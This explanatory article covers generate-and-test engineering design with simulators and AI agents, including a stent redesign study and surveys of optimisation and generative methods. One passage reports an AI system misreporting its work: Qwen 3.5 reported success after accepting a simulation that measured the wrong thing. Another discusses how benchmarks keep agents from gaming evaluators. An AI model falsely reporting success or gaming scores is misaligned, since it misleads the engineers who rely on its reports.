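# Generate-and-test engineering design with AI: candidates, simulators, scores and unstated constraints

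## What generate-and-test design is

In generate-and-test design, one program proposes a design for an engineered object, and a second predicts how it would behave and scores it. Earlier scores guide each new proposal. The cycle repeats until time or money runs out, and the result is the best-scoring design found. Engineers have long designed wings, structures, circuits and mechanisms this way. Recently, they have also begun using large language models, which are programs trained on text that can also write code, to propose designs alongside older methods.

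An engineer working by hand follows a similar cycle: draw, analyse, judge and redraw. Design optimisation differs in how designs are judged, according to the university textbook *Engineering Design Optimization* (Martins and Ning, 2022). In the conventional process, a person looks at the analysis and decides whether the design is good enough. In design optimisation, the decision depends strictly on numerical values that somebody defined beforehand. This makes the loop fast, but its typical weakness is that nobody checks what the numbers leave out while it is running.

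### The loop and its vocabulary

A *candidate* is one complete proposed design, in a form that a program can evaluate. *Frontier-Eng* (2026), a benchmark from Navers Lab, uses 47 tasks to measure how well language models improve engineering designs. In one task, fast charging a lithium-ion battery, the candidate is a charging profile: a series of currents and the charge levels at which the charger switches from one current to the next. Electrode thickness and cooling also affect how fast a cell can charge, but the profile doesn't include them, so the search cannot change them. The *parametrisation*, the set of values or section of code that a generator may change, determines which designs the loop can produce.

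The *simulator* computes a candidate's behaviour from a physical model. Martins and Ning note that engineers often call this step "analysis". The battery simulator is a deliberately simplified set of equations for the cell's chemistry, temperature and ageing. A *surrogate* is a fast approximation of a simulator, usually fitted by machine learning to earlier simulation results. *Fidelity* means how closely a simulator or surrogate reproduces the behaviour of the real object. *Frontier-Eng* contains a second charging task with a more detailed electrochemical model, so the same design problem appears at two levels of fidelity.

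The *evaluator* judges each candidate. It consists of the simulator or surrogate, the feasibility checks, and the rule that combines the results into one number, the *score*. In the charging task, the aim is to charge quickly, and the checks are limits on voltage, temperature, long-term degradation and lithium plating (metal that deposits on the electrode and damages the cell). A *stated constraint* is a requirement that the evaluator checks. An *implicit constraint* is one that an acceptable design must meet even though the evaluator does not check it. For example, if the charger in the finished product cannot switch currents as abruptly as the winning profile requires, and nobody put that limit into the evaluator, the profile will pass every check but be useless in the product.

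The *budget* is the limit on what the loop may use, often a number of evaluations. The loop has four steps, described here in the notation of *Frontier-Eng*. A candidate is x, and the budget is B. The feasibility v(x) is 1 if x passes every stated constraint and 0 otherwise, and s(x) is the score, where higher is better.

1. Take a starting design x₀ and run the evaluator on it to obtain v(x₀) and s(x₀).
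2. At each step t from 1 to B, propose a candidate xₜ on the basis of the history, which is the list of all earlier candidates with their feasibility and score.
3. Run the evaluator on xₜ and add xₜ, v(xₜ) and s(xₜ) to the history.
4. After step B, return the candidate with the highest score among those with v = 1.

An infeasible candidate uses up budget just as a feasible one does, but its score is meaningless. *Frontier-Eng* admits only tasks whose starting design is feasible, so the loop always has a feasible design to return. If the simulator involves chance, the score is an average over repeated runs. Many textbooks minimise a quantity f instead of maximising s, which is equivalent if s = −f. Step 2 can generate proposals by making small random changes, using derivatives of the score or having a language model rewrite code.

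### The quality that nobody can compute

U(x) is the quality of design x as the engineer would judge it with full knowledge of how the built object performs, what it costs to make and how it wears. The algorithm does not use U because nobody can compute it. Some of what determines U was never written down, and some depends on conditions of use that no one can list in advance. Engineers learn about U gradually from prototypes, more detailed simulations and years of service, but most of these are too slow to use inside the search loop. The search therefore maximises the score s, which is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that is wanted.

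The design of a flat bar is a simple example of how a score can differ from what the engineer wants. A bar of length L, width b, thickness h and density ρ weighs ρLbh. If the goal is low weight, the score is −ρLbh, which keeps rising as h falls to zero and below. Martins and Ning use this case to explain why thickness needs a lower bound, because without one the optimiser arrives at negative sizes with negative weight. The arithmetic is correct, but the problem leaves out the requirement that thickness be positive, which is so obvious that no engineer would think of stating it to a colleague.

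That error is easy to see. Martins and Ning also consider a vehicle optimised for low weight, which can turn out too expensive to manufacture. Every candidate in this case may be a possible vehicle, but the ranking is wrong because it ignores manufacturing cost. In *Generative Optimization*, Regenwetter, Picard and colleagues (2024) raise similar doubts about a wind-turbine blade, asking how a fixed objective could capture aerodynamic efficiency in changing weather and what short list of constraints could cover all the ways of manufacturing a blade.

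These cases involve two different failures. A candidate with v(x) = 1 can still break an implicit constraint, which makes U(x) very low whatever the score. A candidate can also meet every requirement, stated or not, but rank above a design that the engineer would prefer. A longer run does not fix either failure. The best feasible score cannot fall as the run continues, because step 4 then chooses from a larger set, but the chosen candidate's U can.

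The easiest and most common mistake in modelling an optimisation problem is to leave something out, according to *Design Optimized*, the website of a textbook by Papalambros and Wilde. Martins and Ning think a first formulation is unlikely to yield a valid and practical design. They therefore add a second, slower loop around the automatic search, in which engineers inspect the winning design, change the objective, constraints, variables or model fidelity, and run the search again. In this outer loop, engineers state constraints that had been implicit, often because the winning design has just violated them.

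### What simulators compute, and what they cost

A finite-element simulation is usually used to compute how a solid part deforms under load. Its inputs are the part's shape and material, the places where it is held, and the forces on it. The simulation solves for the displacement, which is how far each point of the part moves. The part settles into the displacement w that has the least total potential energy among those its supports allow. Bendsøe and Kikuchi (1988), in *Generating Optimal Topologies in Structural Design Using a Homogenization Method*, write this energy as F(w) = ½a(w, w) − L(w), where the first term is the elastic energy in the deformed material and the second is the work of the loads. A part has infinitely many points, so the program divides it into small blocks called elements, assumes a simple pattern of displacement within each, and solves for the movement of a finite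 set of points. For an elastic material under small deformations, this means solving a large system of linear equations. The program then calculates strains from the displacements and stresses from the strains, so the evaluator can compare the stresses with what the material can withstand. Simulating a simple bracket may take seconds on a desktop computer, but a crash or metal that bends permanently can take hours or days because the program must solve again for each of many small steps. Smaller elements generally bring the answer closer to the exact solution of the equations, but halving their size in three dimensions multiplies their number by eight.

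A flow simulation does the corresponding job for air, water or blood. The program divides the space around or inside the object into cells and solves for the velocity and pressure in each, so that mass and momentum balance everywhere. It then calculates the drag of a car body or the lift of a wing from the pressure and friction along the surface. Turbulence is the main difficulty, because the smallest eddies are usually far smaller than any practical cell. Most engineering simulations therefore replace some or all of the eddies with a turbulence model, a set of approximate equations for their average effect, and the model's errors carry into the result. Simulating a steady flow past a two-dimensional wing section takes minutes, while a three-dimensional simulation that follows the larger eddies through time can occupy a computing cluster for days.

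A search needs many simulations. At an hour each, a thousand candidates take about six weeks on one machine. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a company that plans wind farms, where turbine wakes, terrain and weather make each evaluation so expensive that the company can test only a few layouts per contract, far fewer than the number of possible layouts calls for. Engineers reduce simulation time by using coarser elements, simpler physics or a surrogate that, once trained, gives a result in a fraction of a second, but these approximations lose fidelity. The loop then maximises the output of the approximation, which is one step further from U than the simulator's output was.

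### From wind tunnels to language models

The phrase "generate and test" dates from early research on artificial intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, described problem solving as the pairing of a generator, which produces possible solutions, with a test, which identifies an actual one. In chess, checkmate is easy to recognise, but nobody has a generator that produces winning moves directly. Chess programs therefore generate many moves and rank them by approximate and often mistaken measures of promise. Engineering design has no exact test like checkmate, so its final test is an approximation too.

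Some of the earliest generate-and-test loops in engineering used no simulator. In 1964 three students at the Technical University of Berlin, Peter Bienert, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, put a foldable plate into a wind tunnel and searched for the shape with the least drag. They already knew the answer was a flat plate, so the experiment was a fair test of the method. Changing one variable at a time failed because the search got stuck at an S-shaped fold. Rechenberg then suggested making small random changes and returning to the old shape whenever the new one was no better. Rechenberg (2000) later reported that after 300 rounds the plate was flat for technical purposes, and the extra drag from its remaining slight curvature was too small to measure. Without a measurable difference in drag, the loop could not select a flatter shape. His book *Evolutionsstrategie* (1973) presents the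 approach as a general method for optimising technical systems.

Each trial in the tunnel required a measurement, so Schwefel's 1965 diploma thesis compares methods by their progress per measurement. According to *A Time Travel to the Early Theory of Evolution Strategies*, estimating the direction of steepest improvement for n settings takes at least n + 1 measurements, whereas a random change takes one. With two settings, the steepest-improvement method advances 0.333 of a step per measurement and random change advances 0.342, and the lead of random change grows with the number of settings. Schwefel also optimised a jet nozzle for thrust by experiment, because no simulation model of it existed. He built each candidate from conical pieces 10 mm long and described it by a list of inner diameters. His random changes could add or remove pieces as well as widen or narrow them. According to TU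 Dortmund's *Optimization of a Two-Phase Nozzle with an ES*, the results were astonishingly good and the final shape was "strange". A physical test of this kind has no modelling error, but it still covers only what the bench measures.

Once computers could simulate structures, the parametrisation became the main limit on which designs a search could find. Through the 1980s, shape optimisation programs moved the boundary of a part, so a part that started without a hole could never acquire one. Bendsøe and Kikuchi removed this restriction by describing a part without its boundary. They started with a block of space and let the density of material vary from 0 to 1 at every point, treating intermediate values as a material full of microscopic holes whose stiffness they could calculate. The search then distributed a fixed volume of material so that the structure deformed as little as possible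 under its loads, and holes appeared where material added little stiffness. The outlines were rough, and they recommended a conventional boundary optimisation as a second stage. Jacobsen, Olhoff and Ronholt (1998) call Bendsøe and Kikuchi's work the landmark paper that introduced topology optimisation for continuous structures.

More recently, researchers have used language models to write the candidates. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which each candidate is a short program. The system gives the model two of the better programs so far and prompts it for an improved version. It then runs the new program and stores it with its score, unless the program crashes, exceeds its time or memory limits, or returns something invalid. The results took on the order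 of a million samples, which would take more than a century on one machine if each evaluation took an hour. One search produced a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, no three of them on a line, which was larger than any previously known. People still supplied part of each program as a fixed skeleton, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues acknowledge may restrict what the search can find.

The score in that problem was the size of the set, which a computer can verify. This was exactly what the mathematicians wanted, so s and U were in effect the same function. AlphaEvolve, a later system, extended the approach to a wider range of scientific and algorithmic problems, and *Frontier-Eng* applies it to engineering tasks, where s and U differ. Its evaluators are read-only, which stops an agent from rewriting them. For the charging task, the paper claims that an agent cannot game the score without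 actually improving the charging physics. However, the task uses a simplified model of that physics, and a charging profile can score well because of an effect that the model omits.

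## A complete example: an AI agent redesigns a stent in fifteen simulations

In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) asked a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to redesign a magnesium stent, a small tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. The model had to lower a single score using at most fifteen simulations, and it lowered the score by 32%. The researchers also measured how much scores vary by chance, tested whether the model was using the simulation results, and had one of its designs run through a more complete simulation that the search never used.

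### The part and the values the agent could change

The stent starts as a magnesium-alloy tube 16 mm across and 39 mm long. A laser cuts it into five rings joined by eight links. Each ring is a zigzag of straight legs and twelve bends, called crowns, so the stent has 60 crowns. Crimping squeezes the stent to about 10 mm across so that it fits on a catheter's balloon. Inside the vessel, the balloon inflates and expands the stent to about 23 mm, and the stent springs back a little when the balloon deflates. Most of the bending happens at the crowns, where the metal stretches permanently. Magnesium alloys have the advantage of dissolving in the body over time, but they tolerate much less stretching than the alloys used in permanent stents. Whether deployment damages the stent therefore depends largely on the strain in the crowns.

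A candidate in this loop is a short text file that sets values in the stent's CAD model. Some values apply to the whole stent, such as the width of the struts and the length of the legs. Others give a single crown its own width or position, or put as many as six smooth bumps on its edges. There are about 1650 values in all, most of which describe bumps. The loop cannot change the tube, the number of rings and crowns, or which crowns carry links, so it cannot produce a stent with six rings.

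GPT-6 Astra worked on the stent in two stages. During a series of pilot sessions, the researchers were still building the loop, and they extended the parametrisation when the agent requested changes that the parametrisation could not yet express. The bumps came from one such request. The researchers then tested the finished loop in the clean run, where the agent had the full parametrisation from the start and no information from the pilot sessions.

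### A two-hour simulation and its score

Dirk Steglich and Jacques Besson had already built a detailed model of this stent's deployment. It simulates crimping, expansion and the release after each, and tracks how damage accumulates in the metal. One run takes 17 hours for the original stent, so fifteen would take more than ten days. Starostina and colleagues used a reduced model that takes about two hours. It starts from the stent as cut, opens it with a rigid cylinder in place of the balloon, then withdraws the cylinder and lets the stent spring back. It leaves out crimping, damage, the vessel wall, the folds of the balloon and manufacturing tolerances. Leaving out crimping is a large simplification because crimping bends the crowns in the opposite direction from expansion. The researchers say that whether the reduced model can reliably replace the full one is outside the scope of their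 study.

The researchers also pinned three points on the middle ring of the reduced model, because a simulated stent that floats freely could slide or spin. Real stents have no such supports, and in the model they put artificial loads on the six nearest crowns.

The score, Q, measures permanent strain. For each crown, a program averages the strain in the five most strained elements. Q is the 90th percentile of the 60 averages, so only six crowns exceed it. Lower is better, and the original stent has Q = 0.1604. The researchers did not use the single highest strain because it depends heavily on the mesh and the supports. Moving the supports to another ring lowered the value for the most strained crown by 10% but Q by only 1.4%. Q stays the same however far the worst six crowns rise above it, so the researchers recorded the peak values separately.

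The stated constraints preserve the stent's function. Its lumen, the inner diameter after it springs back, must be at least 21.249 mm, and it may shorten by at most 1.3605 mm as it expands. It may contain at most 229.19 mm³ of metal and be at most 41 mm long before expansion. It must also obey geometric rules, such as a minimum width for each crown. The lumen and shortening limits are the original stent's values with a small tolerance. The metal limit is exactly the original's volume, so any metal added in one place has to be removed from another.

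### Four loopholes

Before the clean run, Starostina and colleagues closed four loopholes through which a method could appear to win without producing a better stent. The most instructive arises when shortening is measured as a percentage of the stent's length. The original stent loses 1.33 mm of its 38.74 mm, or 3.4%, but a 41 mm stent that loses the same 1.33 mm shortens by only 3.2%. In pilot sessions, the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra several times for a redesign in a single reply. Of the three replies made with the knowledge that the part was a stent, two lengthened it. A percentage limit would have rewarded the extra length, whatever the reason for it. The researchers therefore set every limit as an absolute value or the starting design's own value.

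A design that cannot be built, meshed or solved still uses up a simulation and counts as infeasible, so no method gains by proposing designs that crash the software. The researchers fixed the objective, limits and tolerances before the first call to the model, because someone who picks a tolerance after seeing the results could set it to let a favoured design pass. They also treated two designs as different only if their scores differed by more than the variation from rebuilding the same design.

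That noise arises because every design gets a new CAD solid and a new mesh, so two practically identical stents receive slightly different scores. To measure it, the researchers rebuilt four designs with struts a thousandth of a millimetre thinner and simulated them again. Q changed by at most 0.003, and they set the threshold at 0.004, or 2.5% of the original's score. All four rebuilds scored worse than the designs they copied, as the researchers had expected, because each of the four was the best design of its campaign and the best of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck. The shortening was noisier still, varying by twice its tolerance, and one design that had met the limit no longer met it when rebuilt. The researchers therefore also compared methods under a looser shortening limit of 1.5305 mm.

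### The clean run

The agent could run its own Python programs on the simulation results, which included the strain in every element. It could also check whether a design could be built and how much metal it used, without using up a simulation. It submitted designs in rounds of up to three, with a prediction of the results for each. The original stent used one of the fifteen simulations, which left fourteen.

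In the first round, the agent tried three ideas. Much longer legs lowered Q by 15%, but the stent sprang back too far and broke the lumen limit. Wider crown tips with shorter legs made Q worse. The best idea, adding metal mostly at the tip of each crown and removing it from the shoulders on either side, lowered Q by 24%. This design shortened by 1.44 mm, which broke the main limit but met the looser one. The agent then combined it with longer legs, which had reduced shortening in the first round. Its thirteenth design reached Q = 0.1085, 32% below the original, and met every limit under the strictest reading. The rebuilt version scored 0.1088. The calls to the model cost US$19.44, and the run took 35 hours.

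The winning design barely meets two of its limits. Its metal volume is within 0.3% of the limit, and its lumen is 0.003 mm above the minimum. Rebuilding a design typically shifts the lumen by about 0.005 mm, which is more than that margin, though the rebuilt version still passed. A search that trades one property for another tends to push designs up to their limits, so small errors in a limit or a simulation can determine whether the final design is acceptable.

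The search was smaller than the 1650 values suggest. The agent set 1263 of them at least once, but it usually gave whole families of crowns the same shape, so most designs took only 27 to 40 numbers to describe. A conventional optimiser could handle a problem with that many values more easily than one with 1650, but an engineer would first have to choose the families. The agent chose them itself from the results for the original stent.

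### What the agent took from physics and what from the results

In the first pilot session, GPT-6 Astra received the original stent's results and proposed a redesign in one reply: uniform struts 0.86 mm wide, without the original's narrowed crown tips. The redesign lowered Q by 7.5%, as the model had predicted. To find out where the idea came from, the researchers removed the data on strain in each crown from the prompt. The model still proposed the same kind of change, but about half as large, which suggests that it drew the idea from its general knowledge of how such parts behave.

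Another version of the prompt kept all the numbers but removed the physical context. It called the parameters p1 to p7 and the supports "fixed points", and never mentioned a stent. The model then proposed moving a link away from a crown next to a support. Some of the strain there came from the support, so the change addressed an artefact of the simulation and would not have helped a stent in a vessel. It also failed to improve the score and increased shortening by 66%. The evidence is thin because each version of the prompt had only one reply, but the mistake is easy to understand, since the model could not tell from the numbers alone whether a crown was badly designed or artificially loaded by the simulation.

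The agent could also have based its later designs on prior knowledge and made little use of the simulation results. Starostina and colleagues tested this by replaying the clean run to a certain point, then shuffling the results among similar crowns so that the numbers were plausible but wrong. They let the agent continue twice from the real results and twice from the shuffled ones. After the first round, the agent had to name the three crowns it expected to be most strained in each of six designs. With shuffled results, 14 of its 18 answers were among the five worst crowns in the false data, and only one was among the five that were actually worst. With real results, 12 of 18 were among the actual worst five.

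The researchers repeated the test just before the best design, where the agent had been correcting individual crowns. With real results, both continuations aimed changes at the crowns that were actually most strained, and with shuffled results neither did, so the agent was using the results. However, if the results alone had guided it, the agent would have moved its main reinforcement to the crowns that the shuffled data showed as worst. Instead, it changed settings for the whole stent, and the test does not show why. The researchers describe the outcome as a consistent pattern rather than a statistic.

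### The same stent in an industrial optimiser

For comparison, the researchers ran Tosca, a commercial shape optimiser from Dassault Systèmes, with the same number of simulations. Tosca moves about 17,600 points on the mesh surface in small steps. Its objective was to lower the highest stress on the surfaces it could move while keeping the volume of metal constant. The links, and 0.5 mm patches around the links and supports, stayed fixed, and stress there did not count towards the objective.

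Tosca lowered Q by 10% by its third simulation, but Q fell no further after that. Its own target kept falling, eventually reaching 39% below its starting value, while strain built up in the fixed patches next to the surfaces it was reshaping. One element reached a strain of 0.47. The test data for the alloy end at 0.1766, and beyond that the simulation holds the stress constant however far the metal stretches. Even if the target had covered the patches, stress would have been a poor guide to how far the metal there had stretched.

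Tosca did much better when it started from the redesign that GPT-6 Astra had proposed in a single reply. It lowered Q by a further 14%, or 12% when the researchers rebuilt both the starting design and the result on fresh meshes. The table compares each method's best valid design with the original stent. The two columns on the right exclude the six crowns next to the supports.

| Best valid design | Score Q | Most strained crown | Most strained element |
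|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, clean run | −32% | −32% | −32% |
| Tosca, from the original stent | −10% | −3% | +5% |
| Tosca, from the agent's one-reply redesign | −20% | −21% | −17% |

The comparison favours the agent in some respects. The agent was given the score and every limit, whereas Tosca worked towards a different target and was given no information about lumen or shortening. The researchers tried two Tosca set-ups closer to their own score, but neither produced a design that beat the original stent in the simulations they ran. They think an expert might still optimise this part with Tosca by using a different set-up.

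They also compared methods on two smaller problems. The first was an example bundled with Tosca, a plate with a hole, where the aim is to reduce the highest stress at the edge of the hole. Tosca reduced it by 36%, and language models did better in 9 of 12 runs. Tosca's best shape has a stress of 95.5 MPa on its own coarse mesh but 109.4 MPa on a finer one, because the coarse mesh cannot resolve a sharp step in the edge. The second problem was a single crown with four adjustable values. The strongest conventional method for it was Bayesian optimisation, which fits a surrogate to the results so far and uses it to choose the next candidate. It reduced strain by 8.6% to 15.4%, while the best sessions of four language models reached 19% to 22%. But only one of the six models tested beat the median Bayesian result in two of its three sessions, so the advantage was unreliable when there were fewer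 adjustable values than simulations.

### A check against the full deployment

Steglich ran the original stent and one of the agent's pilot-session designs, which had lowered Q by 25%, through the detailed model of crimping and expansion. The agent never had access to that model, so this was an independent check, like those engineers run before building a winning design. The study reports no such check for the clean run's best design, so only the reduced model supports the 32% figure.

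Most of the results were good. The 90th percentile of crown strain was 14% lower than in the original, and the most strained crown was 24% lower. The model also calculates porosity, the share of tiny voids in the metal. At 0.3% the voids begin to merge, which marks the start of failure. The worst spot in the agent's design reached 0.3% when the stent had opened to 16.1 mm, while the worst spot in the original reached it at 15.2 mm. At full expansion, porosity there was 1.2%, compared with 3.4% in the original, which the researchers report as 63% less damage.

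The agent's design improved strain by 14% in the detailed model, compared with 25% in the reduced model. Crimping may be one reason for the difference, but the detailed model also used a different magnesium alloy, ZX10, so it is unclear how much each contributed. ZX10 accumulates damage faster than the other alloys that Steglich and Besson studied. The agent's design is better than the original in the detailed model, but in both designs the worst spot began to fail long before the stent was fully open.

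The check also revealed drawbacks that had not affected the score. In the agent's design, 8.6% of the metal passed the porosity threshold, compared with 7.0% in the original. Q falls when the most strained crowns improve, even if the strain spreads and pushes more metal past the point where failure starts. The design also needed about 16% more force to crimp, and facing crown tips touched when it was fully crimped. The search could not have detected either crimping problem because its simulation left out crimping. The rules require facing tips to be at least 0.5 mm apart, but only in the stent as cut. The loop had no information about whether a manufacturer would accept the extra force and the contact or reject the design because of them.

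### What the study leaves open

Nobody has built or physically tested any of these designs. In the United States, a stent needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can be sold. FDA's *Non-Clinical Engineering Tests and Recommended Labeling for Intravascular Stents* (2010) recommends testing corrosion, fatigue, radial strength, how securely the stent sits on its balloon and many other properties, and FDA advises further testing for biodegradable stents. The score and limits cover only a few of these properties. Radial strength, the ability to resist the vessel pressing inwards, is a concern because the clean run's best design has legs a fifth longer than the original's, and longer legs generally make a zigzag ring easier to squeeze. The agent acknowledges in its closing summary that its results are "not a fracture, fatigue, or clinical validation".

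GPT-6 Astra was the only language model that redesigned the stent, and it did so just twice, so nobody knows how much the result would vary between runs or between models. The original stent was an openly published research design, and a commercial stent that engineers have already refined might have less room for improvement.

People also wrote the simulation set-up, the score and the limits. In a separate experiment, Starostina and colleagues asked six language models to write all of these for a simpler task, shaping a bar so that it strains as little as possible when pulled. Five of the models produced a working study in most of their sessions. The weakest, Qwen 3.5, did so in one of nine sessions. In three others, it reported success after accepting a simulation that ran but measured the wrong thing, such as one with a pulling force of zero.

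## How candidates are produced

In the stent study, a language model proposed each new design by editing a text file of settings. Engineers also use evolutionary, gradient-based and Bayesian methods, as well as generative models trained on existing designs. Some of these methods need only each candidate's score, while others need derivatives, a collection of earlier designs or a written description of the problem. A method that uses more information usually needs fewer simulations, and the kind of information affects which unstated requirements its designs happen to meet.

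*AutoEnergyDesign* (Buonanno, Fabozzi and Valenti, 2026) compares several generators on the same problem, the energy system of an office building in Naples. A candidate consists of seven on/off choices, such as whether to install a battery, and 18 settings, such as the area of solar panels. The simulator runs the system hour by hour for a year. The score is the total cost over 25 years, and a feasible design must meet all demand for electricity, heating and cooling. Only 20% of the designs from random search, which picks every value by chance, met the demand. After 300 simulations, the median result of random search cost 15% more than the best design in the study.

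### Evolutionary search

The simplest evolutionary method, the (1+1) evolution strategy, keeps one parent design and tests one altered copy at a time. Rechenberg searched for the shape of his folding plate in much the same way. In the version Buonanno and colleagues tested, each copy differs from its parent in one to three values. On/off choices flip, and settings move by a random, usually small, amount. The copy replaces the parent only if it is feasible and cheaper.

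The size of the random steps grows by a factor of 1.5 after each improvement and shrinks by a factor of 1.5^(1/4), about 1.11, after each failure. Four failures cancel one improvement, so the step size settles where about one step in five is an improvement.

Evolutionary search uses only the simulator's score, so it works with almost any simulator, but it needs many evaluations. In the energy problem, five of ten runs came within 1% of the best design, after a median of 192 simulations. The other five did not come that close within 300. One of them ended with a small solar field and a cost 36% above the best, which can happen when a search accepts only improvements and no small change helps. Genetic algorithms reduce this risk by keeping a population of designs and combining parts of different ones, but they usually need even more evaluations.

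### Gradient-based shape and topology optimisation

A gradient-based method also uses the derivatives of the score, which give the effect of a small change in each value. It can then change all the values at once in a direction that improves the score. The adjoint method calculates all the derivatives from the simulator's equations, usually with about as much computation as one more simulation, whereas estimating them by simulation takes an extra run for each value.

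Felten, Apaza and colleagues (2025), in *EngiBench*, provide a library of engineering design problems that includes a beam divided into 5000 small cells. As in Bendsøe and Kikuchi's method, a candidate gives each cell a density between 0 and 1. The simulator solves K(x)u = f, where x is the list of densities, K the stiffness matrix, f the loads and u the displacements. The aim is to minimise the compliance c = fᵀu, which measures how far the beam gives way under its load. Changing the density xᵢ of one cell changes K and u but not f, so differentiating the equation gives

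(∂K/∂xᵢ)u + K(∂u/∂xᵢ) = 0.

Solving this for ∂u/∂xᵢ and inserting the result into the derivative of c gives

∂c/∂xᵢ = −uᵀ(∂K/∂xᵢ)u.

One simulation gives every quantity on the right-hand side, so all 5000 derivatives take almost no extra computation. Most other scores require solving one more system of equations of the same size.

The optimiser uses the derivatives to move material to the cells where it adds the most stiffness, while keeping the total amount of material within a limit. Many programs make the stiffness of a cell proportional to the cube of its density. A half-dense cell then uses half the material but has only an eighth of the stiffness, so the search moves towards designs whose cells are either solid or empty. The search typically takes tens to a few hundred simulations, even with thousands of variables.

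The method follows the slope from its starting point, so it can stop at a design that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. It also needs a simulator that can supply derivatives. The circuit simulator in EngiBench's power-converter problem cannot supply them, and an on/off choice has no derivative.

### Bayesian optimisation

In Bayesian optimisation, the surrogate fitted to the results so far gives each untested design x a predicted score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). A common way to choose the next candidate is to calculate the *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best score so far, s*, counting any result below s* as zero. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, then

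EI(x) = (μ − s*)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (μ − s*)/σ,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution. The first term favours designs with a high predicted score and the second favours uncertain ones. Suppose the best score so far is 10. A design with a predicted score of 10.1 and an uncertainty of 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.11. A design with a predicted score of only 9 but an uncertainty of 2 has an expected improvement of 0.40, so the method tests it first. After each simulation, the program updates the surrogate and calculates the expected improvement again.

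The method works best with a few variables and a budget of tens to hundreds of simulations. With many variables, the surrogate has too few results to make useful predictions across the whole space. Buonanno and colleagues used a variant called the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), which compares where good and bad results have occurred and selects candidates that resemble the good ones. Within 300 simulations, no TPE run came within 1% of the best design, and the median result was 2% above it.

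### Models that learn from existing designs

A generative model learns from a collection of designs and produces new ones that resemble them. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one neural network turns random numbers into designs while a second, the discriminator, learns to tell those designs from real ones. The first network trains until its designs are hard to distinguish from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that researchers have added to existing designs. It then generates a new design by starting from pure noise and removing it.

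Some models also take the desired performance as an input. *Generative Inverse Design with Abstention via Diagonal Flow Matching* (de Campos, Krebs and Gottschalk, 2026) describes a model that learns from pairs of a design x and its performance y. For each pair, training samples random noise z and constructs a straight path from (z, y) to (x, 0). The network learns the direction of travel at points along these paths. To generate a design, the program starts from fresh noise and the desired performance, then follows the learned directions to the end. Different noise gives different designs for the same request, so an engineer can choose among them by criteria that the performance figures leave out. However, the model returns a design even for a physically impossible request, so de Campos and colleagues add confidence measures for filtering out unreliable results.

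Once trained, a generative model can generate hundreds of designs in seconds without running a simulation. However, training often requires thousands of designs, and the generated designs must still be simulated afterwards. Engineers can also use a generated design as the starting point for an optimiser. *Generative Optimization*, by Regenwetter and colleagues, reports that this can reach comparable designs in as little as 10% of the optimisation steps.

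A model trained on existing designs can also learn requirements that nobody stated. The optimiser made a flat bar's thickness negative, but a model trained on real bars will rarely do this because its training data contains no such examples. Bicycle frames on sale leave room for the rider's legs and for welding the joints, whether or not anyone wrote those requirements down, so a model that imitates these frames tends to produce designs that meet the same requirements.

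A model can learn an unstated requirement from existing designs only if the requirement shaped those designs and shows up in the values that describe them. A list of tube dimensions doesn't describe the quality of a weld. If an optimiser produced the designs, they may also break requirements that the optimiser ignored, and the model learns from them. EngiBench's beam problem, for instance, has a rule that limits how far edges may lean from the vertical, so that the beam can be manufactured. The rule often stopped the optimiser from converging when little material was available, so Felten and colleagues left it out of the dataset. Training on those beams therefore doesn't teach a model to follow the rule.

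Even when the data reflect a requirement, the model learns only a tendency to meet it. Felten and colleagues trained models on optimised beams and heat-conducting structures, then gave them a limit on the amount of material. A GAN exceeded the limit in 68% of its beams and 75% of its heat conductors, and a diffusion model did so almost every time. The researchers could not explain the diffusion result and caution that they had done little tuning.

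### Training with invalid designs

Training such models on invalid designs as well as valid ones can make them more reliable. Most generative models train only on valid designs, which gives them little information about where validity ends. An invalid design, such as a bicycle frame in which one tube stops just short of its joint, can be almost identical to a valid one. In *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data*, Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues (2023) therefore trained a GAN on both kinds.

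Its discriminator sorts designs into three classes: valid examples, invalid examples and designs from the generator. For a design x, it estimates

p_valid(x) / (p_valid(x) + p_invalid(x) + p_generated(x)),

where each p is how densely that class occurs around x. The generator learns to make designs for which this value is high. A second part of the training objective rewards variety, because a model that learns to avoid invalid designs can end up producing only a few safe kinds.

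The researchers first tested the method on artificial problems in which each design is a point in a plane and some regions are invalid. In one problem, a model trained on 16,000 valid points generated invalid points 11.9% of the time. Training on 1,000 valid and 1,000 invalid points, an eighth as much data, reduced this to 2.0%.

The gains were less consistent on twelve engineering tasks. Compared with an ordinary GAN, the new method significantly reduced the share of invalid designs on eight of them. The share fell from 1.7% to 0.5% for welded beams and from 4.8% to 3.8% for a car structure in a crash. For bicycle frames it rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, though not significantly. For ship hulls it fell only from 94.0% to 92.1%, so the model was still nearly useless without a filter. An older method, which puts invalid and generated designs in the same class, often produced fewer invalid designs,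 but its designs were less varied.

The choice of invalid examples also matters. In a topology optimisation task, an ordinary GAN produced structures with disconnected pieces 32.8% of the time. Training with invalid examples made by adding loose patches of material to good structures lowered this to 17.6%. Using the ordinary GAN's own failures instead lowered it to 14.8%, probably because they look more like valid designs and so mark the boundary between valid and invalid more precisely.

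A person or program must still label the invalid examples. Labels can help when an engineer recognises a bad design but cannot write a rule for it, since they can stand in for the rule. They cannot help with a requirement that nobody has noticed. If a program can already check a requirement, engineers can also add that check to the evaluator or use it to discard invalid proposals.

### The pull towards past designs

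Generative models tend to stay close to what people have built before, which helps them meet unstated requirements. But Regenwetter and colleagues warn in *Generative Optimization* that an optimiser starting from a model's proposals may miss better designs outside the range of the training data. A new material or manufacturing process can make such designs possible, but the model has no examples of them.

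Avoiding invalid designs can make this worse, because the best design often lies close to a limit, as the winning stent did. Regenwetter and colleagues found that models trained to produce valid designs tend to produce few near these limits. This is partly why the researchers added the reward for variety. In their tests, a larger reward made the generated points resemble the valid data more closely but made more of them invalid.

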